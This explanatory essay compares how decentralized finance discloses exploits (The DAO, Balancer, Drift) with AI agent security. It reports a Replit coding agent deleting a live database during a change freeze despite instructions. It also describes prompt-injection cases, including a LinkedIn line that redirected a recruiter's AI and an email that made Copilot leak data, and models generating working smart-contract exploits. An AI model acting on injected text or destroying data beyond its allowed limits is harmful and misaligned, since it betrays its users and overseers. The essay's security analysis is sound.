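# What AI Agent Security Can Learn from How Decentralized Finance Discloses Exploits

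## What are DeFi exploits and AI agent exploits?

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is financial services such as lending and exchange that run mainly as programs on public blockchains, without a bank or broker. The programs hold customers' money directly. Anyone can read most of them, and one mistake in a program can let a stranger take all the money it holds. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, accounts or code instead of only answering in text. People now give agents access to things worth stealing or breaking, such as mailboxes, customer databases and company code. An exploit is the use of a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend, and both fields have them. DeFi has dealt with its exploits in public for about ten years. Agent security is much younger, and it isn't obvious how many of DeFi's habits would work there.

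### A loan without a bank

A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers keep copies of it and follow common rules for adding entries in batches called blocks. Each entry is a transaction, a request to change the ledger that its sender signs with a private key. On Ethereum, the blockchain that held more than half of DeFi's money at the 2021 peak, the ledger stores programs as well as balances. These programs, called smart contracts, hold and move assets by their own rules. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes the ledger as having a state *s* at any moment, which includes everyone's balances. A contract supplies functions of the form *T*(*s*, *tx*) → *s′*, which take the state and a transaction *tx* and return a new state. No person reviews the request before the function runs, so a caller can take any money that the function as written lets them take.

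A DeFi protocol is a financial service that runs mainly on smart contracts. In a lending protocol, savers deposit dollar-backed tokens in a common pool and earn interest. Ana wants to borrow $100 from the pool. The contract can't check her salary or take her to court, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. She locks up $150 of ether, Ethereum's currency, and receives her $100. If the price of ether falls too far, the contract lets anybody repay her debt and take the collateral at a discount, so the savers can lend to her without knowing who she is.

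All of this depends on the dollar price of the collateral. The contract has no direct access to that price, so it relies on a price feed, called an oracle. If someone misconfigured the feed so that a token worth $1 counted as $1,000, a borrower could lock up $10 worth of tokens, borrow more than $6,000 of the savers' money and never repay it. This would be an exploit, even though nobody had to guess a password and every step followed the contract's code.

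Price feeds are a common weak point. Among the 181 incidents that Zhou and colleagues collected from 2018 to 2022, attacks on price oracles were the most frequent type, at 15%. The lending protocol Moonwell blamed a misconfigured feed in its official post-mortem of one incident. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the faulty change had passed an automated review, a human review and reportedly an outside audit. Other exploits start from coding mistakes, from designs that permit something closer to market manipulation, or from outside the contract, as when a thief obtains an operator's private key.

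### Four features of the DeFi setting

Every DeFi transaction goes into a ledger that anyone can download, so after a theft, outsiders can trace the money and see which functions the thief used without relying on the victim's account. But the ledger lists users by address rather than name. A thief can also send funds through a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to hide who paid whom, or move them into currencies such as Monero that conceal transfers by design. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found 33 attackers who had dealt with centralized exchanges in ways that might identify them.

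The code is mostly public too. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project of two research training programs, MATS and Anthropic Fellows, counted 39,000 recently launched tokens that had traded on one large blockchain in September 2025. Of these, 23,500 had verified source code on the usual public site. The rest still exposed their compiled code, which is harder to read but not secret. In Sui's *AI Is Reshaping the Smart Contract Security Arms Race*, a blockchain company's write-up of an expert panel, the head of the verification firm Certora called closed source a mirage because AI has become so good at reconstructing programs from compiled code. Another panelist agreed about code, but his firm had dropped a plan to publish its specifications because they would show attackers which parts nobody had checked well. Public code also doesn't reveal how carefully a team guards its keys, and a third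 panelist traced some of the biggest recent thefts to poorly guarded keys.

A flaw in a smart contract is worth roughly what an attacker could withdraw, whereas pricing a flaw in most software requires guessing who might use it and what the clean-up would cost. Xiao and colleagues found that the takings depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex the code was. A flaw's value can therefore change over time. One flaw they found would have yielded about $2,500 when they tested it in October 2025, and nearly $19,000 at the June peak, when an attacker could have withdrawn more money.

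Finally, a confirmed transfer is hard to reverse. By default, nobody can refund a blockchain payment the way a card company can refund a card payment, which is why victims sometimes bargain with the thief. But many protocols have operators who can freeze or upgrade them, and the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can often block an address. In the extreme case, the people who run a blockchain can agree to change the ledger itself, as Ethereum's did in 2016.

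### Agents, and what can go wrong with them

The model inside an agent only produces text. When that text names a tool in an agreed format, software around the model runs the tool, which might search the web, edit a file or send an email. The software then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. Permissions determine what the tools can access. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) therefore treats an agent's failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behavior combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

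A case reported by the Daily Dot shows how that combination can go wrong. A man named Mattis added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking for a flan recipe. A recruiter's AI tool read the profile, treated the line as an instruction and put the recipe in an email. This was prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. It needed an agent that could both read a stranger's words and send email. If the agent had also had access to private files, the same weakness could have exposed them.

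Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older database problem in which data that a visitor typed into a form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating the data from the command. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training and filters can lower the risk but not remove its source. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. This complicates disclosure, because an investigator can usually point to the faulty line or setting in a DeFi lending contract, but a model may have no such line.

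Three situations get mixed up under the heading of "AI agent incidents", and they call for different reports:

- In an **agent exploit**, an attacker makes somebody else's agent misuse its access. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data.
- In an **agent failure**, there is no attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone.
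- An agent can also be **the attacker's tool**, doing what its user wants to a third party's system.

The first two cases come from Kumar and colleagues, who note that the Replit deletion did real damage, while the Copilot work showed that damage was possible, with no documented harm to a customer. Xiao and colleagues provide evidence from simulation for the last kind. They gave ten models 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and the models produced working exploits for 207. Two agents, using models that are now a year old, then searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running one of the agents, GPT-5, cost $3,476, which is close to breaking even.

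### How ordinary software handles a flaw

Outside DeFi, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a browser reports it privately to the maintainer. Both keep it secret during an embargo while the maintainer prepares a fix, often against a deadline. Google's Project Zero team made 90 days a familiar deadline. The flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE, so that everyone who later patches or scans for it can refer to the same flaw. The maintainer then releases the fix, and one or both sides publish the details. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, says the purpose is to let every affected party protect itself before the public learns of the flaw.

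The procedure depends on having a maintainer to contact. Xiao and colleagues could find no contact for the developer responsible for one of the two new flaws they discovered, and four days after the discovery a real attacker exploited it to take about $1,000. The procedure also depends on releasing a fix before attackers work out what it repairs, which is harder when the code and any changes to it are public.

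Unlike a CVE, which describes a flaw, a post-mortem describes an event, including its timeline, cause, losses and remedies. The term comes from medicine, and engineers adopted the practice because when one bridge or aircraft fails, others of the same design may still be in use. In the 2010s, engineers at Etsy, Google and other web companies popularized "blameless" post-mortems, which focus on what in the system let an error through rather than on whom to punish. Aviation also has a tradition of confidential reporting, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) uses NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for sharing AI incidents. DeFi instead discloses exploits publicly, partly because of its first major disaster.

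### The DAO

The DAO was a crowdfunded investment fund on Ethereum that predated the term DeFi. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016. Critics voiced their worries publicly from the start. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer recalls that he and two colleagues published a call for a moratorium while they were still typing it, with hundreds of strangers reading along. Three days before the theft, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that people were already discussing a related weakness on public forums.

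On June 17 an attacker began to drain the fund. Sirer compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over the notes before it updates the balance, so a customer can keep withdrawing. Estimates of the loss ranged from $40 million to $60 million because the count of stolen coins and the price of ether both changed. While the draining was still under way, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, posted a public notice, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016). It proposed a software change that would freeze the coins, and gave separate advice to miners (the operators who add blocks), exchanges and token holders. He could hardly have done this privately, because no one was in charge and thousands of people had to install any remedy.

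Not everyone agreed that there was anything to remedy. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on a research blog that had backed the moratorium, questioned the same day whether the event was a hack. It argued that The DAO had no specification apart from its code, and that the attacker had understood the code better than its developers. According to Fortune (2016), an open letter claiming to come from the attacker made the same case and thanked The DAO for the "reward". Outsiders also scrutinized the proposed remedy. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) include a warning that the freeze would itself open Ethereum to attack, and the developers abandoned the freeze.

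That left a hard fork, a change of rules that every participant must either adopt or reject. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on behalf of the developers that "no decision is the right one" and let a community vote set the default in their software. The fork went through on July 20, and roughly 85% of miners followed it. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ether, including coins that white hats (friendly hackers) had secured, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. The fork moved particular balances and left other people's transactions alone, so it was narrower than the full rollback that some press accounts described.

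*The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) describes two objections to the fork. Opponents argued that if "code is law", overriding the code, even to undo a theft, defeats the purpose of a blockchain. They also objected that some of the influential people lobbying for the fork had helped build The DAO and stood to benefit. A minority kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, with the attacker's coins still in place. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explains that everyone who had held ether before the split therefore now held both currencies.

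Sirer credits the episode with making audits standard practice, though he is looking back as a participant, not a neutral historian. Support for reversals did not last. The Defiant reported that in a poll about three years later, 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said such an intervention is never acceptable, though the money at stake was hypothetical. Within five weeks of the exploit, people had debated its cause, the remedy and the definition of theft on open blogs and forums, and later DeFi victims have mostly done the same. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms from AI, includes Daian's *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016), although no AI was involved.

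### Earlier comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of how DeFi and AI agent developers disclose exploits. The closest works borrow from ordinary software security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* asks the AI community to adopt flaw reports, disclosure programs and safe harbors, which are promises not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. *Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons from decades of software failures for people working on advanced AI, suggests using bounties to expose risks inside private companies. *Toward Web 4.0* brings agents and blockchains together, but its subject is trust between them. The following sections therefore draw on separate literatures about DeFi security, software disclosure and agent incidents, and much of the connection between them is inference that no study has tested.

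## How is a DeFi post-mortem made?

When a DeFi protocol loses money, its own post-mortem is usually one of the last accounts to appear. Security firms, amateur investigators and journalists can all read the same ledger, so they tend to be arguing about what happened before the victim publishes its report. The theft from Balancer in November 2025 is a good example because people left public records of nearly every stage. Balancer is a decentralized exchange where traders swap tokens against pools that depositors have filled, and smart contracts set the prices.

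### The first hours

The attack began at 07:46 UTC on November 3. Rekt's *Balancer*, an account on the hack-chronicling site rekt.news, credits the monitoring company Hypernative with spotting abnormal trades at that minute. Within 20 minutes Hypernative's emergency controls had triggered, and a minute later Balancer had frozen every pool it could of the newest vulnerable type. The first public alert that Rekt records came after the freeze, almost half an hour into the attack, when PeckShield, a security firm that watches blockchains, posted "Hi Balancer, you may want to take a look". Five minutes later PeckShield put the loss at $70.8 million. A post like this warns users and shows potential clients that the firm was watching.

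The pause seems to have come several minutes before the public alarm, and a private arrangement made it possible. Balancer could not pause older pools because its time-limited power to do so had expired, and SecurityWeek reported that those pools took most of the damage.

Balancer's team meanwhile ran a "war room", an emergency call to coordinate containment, recovery and public messages. These calls are private, so outsiders learn what happened in them only if someone publishes a timeline. Other organizations acted on their own authority. StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, used its control over the token to recover about $19 million of it within 90 minutes. About two hours in, the operators of Berachain, a separate blockchain with an exchange built from Balancer's code, halted the whole chain. They had little time to study the problem because copycat thieves had appeared within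 53 minutes.

Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025), published at 10:12 UTC, cites a post in which Balancer acknowledged an exploit and said its teams were investigating. Rekt's claim that Balancer took more than eight hours to confirm the exploit is therefore too harsh. The eight hours can only refer to a longer statement, which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted that day. In it, Balancer said it had paused whatever it could, mentioned its past audits and bug bounties, and warned users about fraudulent messages, which are common when thousands of worried depositors are looking for instructions.

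### Two causes in circulation

Investigators start tracing stolen money from address to address while it is still moving. They publish what they find, partly so that exchanges and token issuers know what to freeze. After the Balancer exploit, the crypto news site ForkLog reported that one issuer had frozen 1.3 million euro-backed tokens and that the blockchain company Sonic Labs had blocked wallets linked to the suspected attacker. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* later found that someone had got around Sonic's block and laundered $3.3 million.

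The cause took longer to establish. *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first sound technical explanation to 10:30 UTC, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the attack began. The contracts rounded some amounts in a direction that could favor the trader over the pool, and the attacker found a way to make many of these tiny errors add up. The first analysts had wrongly blamed access control, the rules about who may use which function of a contract.

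The wrong explanation kept circulating after the right one was published. The Record's story that day attributed the theft to faulty access controls, and the security firm Halborn repeated the mistake in an explainer. Bankless, a crypto media company, cited a count of 27 exchanges that reused Balancer's code. Any of their teams that looked for an access problem would have been checking the wrong part of the code. Wang and colleagues argue that the early explanations made these exchanges harder to defend.

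The security firm BlockSec published its *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) two days after the theft. It called some competing interpretations misleading, said that nobody had yet fully clarified the cause, and gave its own account of the rounding error. The next day it added a note that Balancer's preliminary report had confirmed this account. The article ends by recommending BlockSec's monitoring product. Explaining a famous case correctly before the official report comes out is good advertising, which largely explains why security firms publish such analysis for free. Competition also gives firms a reason to catch each other's mistakes, though it rewards them for publishing before they are sure.

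### What the official report should contain

Balancer issued its report in two steps, which is common. In the preliminary version, it promised a later one with "validated totals, transaction references" and details of recovered funds. A complete post-mortem has five parts: a timeline, the root cause, contributing factors, the loss, and fixes with a named person or team responsible for each.

The root cause is the flaw without which the theft could not have happened. Contributing factors are whatever let the flaw survive or made the damage worse. At Balancer, these included the expired power to pause and a gap between audits. Outsiders can reconstruct that gap only because the auditors published their own accounts. Trail of Bits, a former auditor, explained in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that the code it first reviewed, in April 2021, did not yet contain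 the flaw, though it had found similar rounding problems and written an appendix about them. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) at OpenZeppelin, another former auditor, also wrote that they had audited earlier versions, before the flaw was introduced. Certora, which worked for Balancer during the crisis, had mathematically verified in 2022 that the pools could not issue more claims than they had assets, but that proof did not cover rounding.

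Each firm had a reputation to protect, but each account may well be accurate. Together, they describe a product with more than a dozen audit reports, none of which fully covered a dangerous piece of arithmetic. An official report that gave only "rounding error" as the cause would omit that gap in the audits, which is probably the more useful lesson for other protocols.

Although the ledger is public, estimates of a loss can differ because people count different things. Estimates for Balancer ran from about $111 million to $128 million, depending on whether they included copycats and exchanges that reused the code. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* gives the totals from Balancer's final post-mortem as $121.1 million stolen, of which Balancer and its helpers "protected or recovered" $45.7 million, or 38%. That $45.7 million includes $19.3 million that the pause protected,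 which presumably never left the pools. AMBCrypto subtracts the full $45.7 million to say the thieves kept $75.4 million, which is correct only if the $121.1 million also includes the paused money. In that case, about $102 million left the pools, and roughly a quarter of it came back.

The rescued money is easier to check. A proposal on Balancer's public forum, *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, lists about $8 million by network and rescuer, often with the refund transaction, plus $19.7 million that StakeWise was returning separately. A contributor then posted a file showing what each depositor was due, with the code that calculated it, and asked people to check their own entries. Several depositors objected in the same thread to having to claim their money at all.

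AMBCrypto reports that Balancer disabled the contracts that could create new pools with the flaw and sped up its move to a newer version without it. These fixes may not matter for much longer, because Harrison (2026), in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, reported that the head of Balancer Labs had proposed winding the exchange down after attempts to restore its profits failed.

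### How reports fall short

Sometimes the flaw is in a supplier's software. *Vyper hack timeline* (Chen, 2023) describes a flaw in a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's text into the code a blockchain runs. The flaw exposed many contracts on several blockchains at once because their developers had all used faulty versions of the compiler. Chen took part in the response, and his account also covers how people disclosed the flaw and recovered money. A team affected by such a flaw can truthfully blame its supplier and say no more, but its depositors would still want to know whether the team had any way to notice the problem, and whether it has one now. The misconfigured price feed at Moonwell raises a similar question about the reviews that missed it.

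Other victims publish no findings. In November 2026 the swap service Chainflip lost $12 million, apparently because someone had obtained its signing key. The theft was puzzling, since Chainflip replaced the key every three days and no single operator was supposed to hold more than a part of it. According to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, Chainflip said it had identified how the key leaked and had prevented a repeat, but it had not published its findings. Chainflip may have had good reasons to wait, such as a police investigation. Until it publishes, though, operators of similar systems can't check for the same weakness, and outsiders can't tell whether the fix works. The ledger offers limited help, because a transaction signed with a stolen key looks like any other. It also didn't quickly settle the size of the loss, which blockchain researchers initially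 estimated at around $4.9 million.

### Drift, where the ledger was not enough

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026. The opening stages went much as they had at Balancer. According to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, the head of Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, posted that he was "not 100% fully certain yet" but that someone might be exploiting Drift. He had already alerted Circle, an issuer of dollar-backed tokens. Twenty minutes later, another outsider had identified two addresses and about $200 million in transfers, and noticed that the operation had been under way for a week. Drift acknowledged the problem nearly an hour after the first public alarm. It asked people to stop depositing and added that this was not an April Fools' joke. The theft had taken 12 minutes, according to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*, an outside incident report.

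Drift's first explanation that night, quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), was that an attacker had rapidly taken over the administrative powers of its Security Council. A small group of people held those powers jointly, and several had to approve any important change. According to Drift's account, relayed by wublock in *Drift Loses $285 Million*, the attacker had collected enough approvals in advance and saved them for later. Drift thought the signers had most likely fallen for targeted deception or disguised transactions, but it did not yet know. Outsiders could see on the ledger that the approvals were valid, but could not tell from it why the signers had given them.

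Drift's staff explained the exploit in a preliminary report, which Stocktwits' *The Biggest DeFi Exploit Of The Year* (2026) dates to the following Saturday. The report described a six-month deception and ruled out an ordinary contract flaw, according to BitPinas' *Drift Protocol Hack Explained*. CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* adds that contact began around October 2025 at a major crypto conference. The attackers posed as a trading firm and met contributors in person. They also deposited $1 million to appear genuine, according to SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift’s $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community*. They eventually got malware onto contributors' devices, then quickly erased the evidence. Drift froze its remaining functions, removed the compromised wallets from the group that approved changes, and hired the forensics firm Mandiant.

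Rival firms could check Balancer's explanation by rerunning the arithmetic. Most of Drift's account is testimony, so readers can't check it that way and have to rely on Drift, Mandiant and anyone else with access to the devices and messages. Drift also has a reason to favor this account, since it would surely rather have been the victim of a patient state operation than of careless signing. Still, the account may well be true, and other investigators broadly accept it.

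Retellings also tend to leave out uncertainty. Drift linked the theft to a North Korean group with "medium-high confidence". By April 27, the law firm Crowell & Moring was telling its clients in *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) that North Korean actors had carried out the theft, with no qualification in that sentence.

### Rekt and the archives

Journalists and list-keepers write the version of events that most people will later find. One of them, Rekt, retells thefts in a mocking style but also compiles information from many sources. For its Balancer article, Rekt gathered scattered posts into one timeline, made its own count of the loss, credited about two dozen people, companies and news outlets, and asked readers to send in missing transactions. Rekt doesn't need the victim's cooperation, so a long and unflattering account of a failure may appear online even if the protocol's team publishes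 nothing.

Rekt makes mistakes too, and the eight-hour silence was one. It also says it verified $111 million in withdrawals by the main attacker, but its own subtotals for that attacker add up to $93.4 million. The $111 million includes about $18 million from related exchanges, and a white hat had rescued most of that $18 million.

Incident lists leave out even more detail. BlockSec's list of the top ten incidents of 2025 puts Balancer's losses at over $125 million, with about $45 million "reportedly recovered". Someone comparing recovery rates could not tell from this entry that part of the $45 million had probably never left the pools. Wang and colleagues looked at several public trackers, including Rekt's, and found mostly short summaries without the transaction-level detail needed to verify them.

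Contributors to DeFiHackLabs, a volunteer archive, write programs that reproduce past thefts. Each program makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time and repeats the theft there, so no real money moves. This is a stricter test of an explanation than whether it sounds plausible, because a wrong explanation will often fail to reproduce the loss. But many of the programs just replay what the thief did, with the same addresses and numbers, which can succeed even if the contributor has misunderstood why the theft worked. Of 105 programs that Wang and colleagues examined, only three contained explicit checks that the theft had produced the expected result, and two no longer ran.

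### Post-mortems by AI agents

Wang and colleagues built TxRay to do this work automatically. It passes one or more transactions from a suspected theft to a team of AI agents. One agent gathers records from the ledger, a second drafts an explanation of the cause, and a third checks the draft for faults and sends it back if anything lacks evidence. Speculative wording and unknowns made up 85% of the reasons for rejection. Three more agents then decide what a successful reproduction must show, write the reproduction, and test it on a copy of the blockchain. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old, without web search.

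The main trial used thefts that DeFiHackLabs had recorded between October 2024 and November 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The researchers began with 120 incidents and removed six because they counted only exploits that anyone could have carried out with public information. For each of the remaining 114, two professional security researchers judged whether TxRay had found the true cause. It had in 105 cases (92%), and it produced a working reproduction for each of those. Finding the cause took a median of 29 minutes and cost about $3.

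Balancer was among the nine failures. TxRay started from a transaction in the later part of the theft and failed to trace back to the one that had triggered the flaw. It failed in the same way on one other theft. In two cases it could not decode the raw data, in two it got the protocol's intended behavior wrong, and in three it wrongly identified ordinary market mechanics as the cause.

The researchers also ran TxRay on live incidents for 62 days from December 2025, feeding it transactions that people had flagged on X. It correctly set aside four alerts that fell outside its definition and explained 17 of the other 20. For 13 incidents, they could compare its timing with that of the first correct public explanation by a human expert. TxRay was first to explain eight of them correctly, by a median of more than three hours. Experts were faster in three, by 15 minutes at most. At Balancer, a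 lead like TxRay's would have mattered to the teams running copied code.

One of its two wrong answers concerned Truebit, the largest of the 20 losses at $26.4 million. This might be chance, but a high average score is less reassuring if the errors fall on the largest losses. Dividing the work among agents also mattered. A single agent with the same tools and a short set of instructions explained only five of the 20, and one with much fuller instructions explained 11.

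TxRay covers the parts of a post-mortem derivable from the ledger, mainly the sequence of transactions and the technical cause. It does not cover why auditors missed a flaw or who should fix what, and the researchers say that complex cases still need human analysts. They also exclude attacks that use stolen keys or deceive staff, so TxRay could not have explained what happened at Drift.

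## How do audit contests work, and could AI agents be tested that way?

In an audit contest, a project pays outsiders to look for flaws in its code before those flaws cost anyone money. The project opens its code to them for a few weeks and divides a prize pool among those who report real problems. Code4rena, the platform that introduced the format to DeFi, called participants wardens and the projects sponsors. It announced its closure in 2026, but its rulebook describes in detail how a contest runs.

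### From frozen code to public report

The sponsor first sets the scope by naming the exact files that wardens should examine and listing the problems it already knows about. Flaws from earlier audit reports generally count as known. The sponsor also agrees not to repair anything until the contest ends, unless somebody reports a severe flaw in code that already holds money. If it repaired an ordinary flaw during the contest, wardens still working on that flaw would lose their chance to report it, and everyone else could see from the repair where to look.

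In a contest for a protocol called Numoen, Code4rena divided a $50,000 pool into $42,500 for serious flaws, $5,000 for reports on minor ones, and $2,500 for suggestions that would make the code cheaper to run.

Wardens then typically have one to three weeks to review the code. Under Code4rena's definitions, a High flaw lets someone steal or destroy assets, while a Medium flaw disrupts the service or leaks value under stated conditions. For most Ethereum-style contracts, wardens reporting either kind had to supply a program that demonstrated the flaw in the sponsor's own test setup, unless they had a good record. Anyone who discussed a finding in public before the final report risked disqualification. If the flaw was in code that the sponsor had copied from another project, as 27 exchanges had copied Balancer's, the warden had to tell the original project first and give Code4rena only a placeholder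 with a hash, a digital fingerprint that hid what the warden had written but could later be used to prove it.

A judge, who receives a share of the pool, sorts the submissions. Two reports are duplicates if they have the same root cause, which the judge tests by asking whether a reasonable fix for one would also stop the other. Wardens who find the root cause but miss the worst thing an attacker could do with it may get only 25%, 50% or 75% of the credit.

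These rules shape what people look for. Code4rena treated tiny losses, including rounding errors, as low risk. A warden who had noticed Balancer's rounding error without working out how to make the losses accumulate might have earned nothing. It also assumed that administrators were trustworthy and careful, and gave little or no credit for phishing, so a contest would not have covered the deception at Drift.

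After the judge's preliminary decisions, the sponsor and qualified wardens have 48 hours to object. The judge makes a final ruling, and Code4rena pays the awards in two batches. It usually publishes a report and all the submissions, though sponsors can ask for more privacy. Payment doesn't depend on whether the sponsor repairs the flaw. Checking the repairs is a separate job, and Code4rena's website once listed a $3,000 "mitigation review" for the wallet company THORWallet.

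### What one flaw pays

Wardens earn shares, and the value of a share depends on how many shares the whole contest produces. According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, its guide to payments, each of *n* wardens who report the same High flaw receives:

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n* shares

For a Medium flaw, the 10 becomes a 3. The judge also picks the best report of each flaw for publication, and its author gets 30% more shares.

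Suppose a contest has $42,500 for serious flaws, as Numoen's did, and the findings other than one High flaw have earned 72 shares in total. (This example ignores the bonuses Code4rena also gave top performers.) If one warden finds the remaining flaw, she gets 10 shares plus the 30% bonus, or 13. That brings the total to 85 shares, worth $500 each. If five wardens find it, the base amount falls to 10 × 0.85⁴, or 5.22 shares, which they split five ways before the bonus is added.

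| | One finder | Five finders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for the flaw, including the bonus | 13 | 5.53 |
| Value of one share | $500 | $548 |
| Paid to the author of the chosen report | $6,500 | $744 |
| Paid to each other finder | none | $572 |

So the four ordinary finders each get less than a tenth of what a lone finder would have received. The sponsor saves nothing, because the difference goes to wardens who found other flaws. In a more extreme case from Code4rena's sample calculation, a lone finder earns $4,798.84, while a warden with full credit for a High flaw that 19 people reported earns $17.05.

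The discount pushes wardens toward unusual flaws and obscure parts of the code. It also encourages them to form teams, since a team counts as one entrant. Five friends who would each have found the same flaw alone get 13 shares as a team, but only 5.53 in total if they enter separately. The discount makes sense if the sponsor wants breadth, but it makes pay depend on how rare a discovery is instead of how dangerous the flaw is, even though thieves can probably also find a flaw that 19 wardens can find.

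Code4rena also wanted to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person enters the same flaw under several names, but its formula can reward them. A lone finder who enters twice loses, because their total drops from 10 shares to 8.5. If one other warden has also reported the flaw, however, one entry earns 4.25 shares and two earn 4.82 together. With four other finders, a second entry raises the cheat's total from 1.04 shares to 1.48. Electisec, a security firm, has also questioned whether the formula always deters repeat entries. Code4rena therefore needed its other defenses, which included rejecting copied reports and reserving the right to demand proof of identity.

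Cantina, a rival platform, divides the full points for a flaw by 1 + 0.8 × (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of finders. Five finders of a High flaw get about 2.4 points each, compared with 10 for a lone finder. This formula reduces points much less than Code4rena's does, but a lone finder who reported the flaw from two accounts would collect 11.1 points in total, so Cantina has even more need to know who its entrants are.

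### Contests and hired auditors

The alternative is to pay a firm a fixed fee to review the code. The largest study of these audits, *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023, revised October 2025), matched nearly 10,000 audit reports to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and to a list of more than 300 thefts. About 46% of the protocols had hired an auditor before launch.

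In the raw data, audited protocols were more likely to suffer a theft than unaudited ones. Audits probably don't cause thefts. Teams with complicated or valuable protocols have more reason to hire auditors, and thieves have more reason to attack those protocols. When the researchers compared audited protocols only with similar unaudited ones, the difference was no longer statistically significant. As a natural experiment, they also used an August 2022 FBI announcement that urged investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. They concluded that having some audit rather than none is not reliably associated with fewer thefts.

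The type of auditor did seem to matter. Protocols that used top-tier firms or what the researchers call decentralized auditors had fewer thefts. But "top-tier" here means having a large market share, which is an imperfect measure of skill. The decentralized group combines contests with bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for flaws in a running service. Only 4% of protocols had used decentralized auditors before launch, when contests usually take place, and the researchers describe these auditors mostly as bounty hunters who work on live protocols. The result for this group is therefore mainly evidence about bounties, and a team can't use it to decide whether $100,000 would do more good in a contest or at an audit firm.

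Timing might also explain some of the apparent benefit. Nearly 80% of the thefts happened within six months of launch, so a team that opens a bounty later has already survived the riskiest period. Landsman and colleagues tried to correct for differences between the teams, but acknowledge that no study of this kind can do so completely.

A narrower analysis, Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (April 2024), used about three years of Code4rena reports to examine whether contests use people's time well. For each contest, it calculated the smallest group of wardens who could have found every credited flaw. The size of this group stayed about the same over the period, even though the number of wardens with credited findings almost doubled. In hindsight, sponsors could have received the same credited findings by paying only a few wardens.

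Sponsors can't pick that group in advance, though. Adding wardens turned up more flaws even after the most skilled had taken part, with diminishing returns. On average, each of the ten highest-ranked wardens found flaws that nobody else did, worth about 9% of a contest's total value when a High flaw counts three times as much as a Medium one. A sponsor may well miss something if one of these wardens skips a contest. Consensys Diligence sells audits, but it said that it had not compared contests with hired firms and was not telling anybody to stop running contests.

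*On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (Len, 2024) was more critical. Len wrote it for Runtime Verification, another firm that sells audits, when five platforms were running ten contests at once. He argued that no leading researcher could examine all ten properly, so some might attract only beginners. He also argued that wardens have a reason to search for the kind of severe flaw they know best and then move on, which could leave dull parts of the code unread. A hired firm can at least promise to read everything. One lead developer told Len that answering wardens' questions took most of his working time for two weeks.

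Len advised spending at most half of the initial security budget on a contest and hiring a firm both before and after it. The advice suits his employer, but the worry about unread code follows from the payment formula. Still, large prizes attract talented people. In a contest for the blockchain company zkSync, one researcher won more than $500,000 of the $1.1 million pool.

### The rise and closure of Code4rena

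Code4rena ran contests for 114 projects in 2023 and received 31,512 submissions, according to its own review of the year. Judges rated 3,005 of them High and 4,003 Medium, together about 22% of the total. These figures include duplicates. Code4rena recorded only 1,607 distinct High flaws in all its years of operation, or roughly three per audit.

The audit firm Zellic bought Code4rena in August 2024. Code4rena's chief executive said in The Block's *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena* (2024) that it would keep operating independently. Zellic said it bought the platform because its own auditors worked to a deadline and had to concentrate on the most critical code, while a crowd could cover the rest. In 2025 Zellic began offering contests "for free". Sponsors paid no platform fee but still had to fund the prizes. They got 96% of the prize pool back if nobody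 found a High or Medium flaw.

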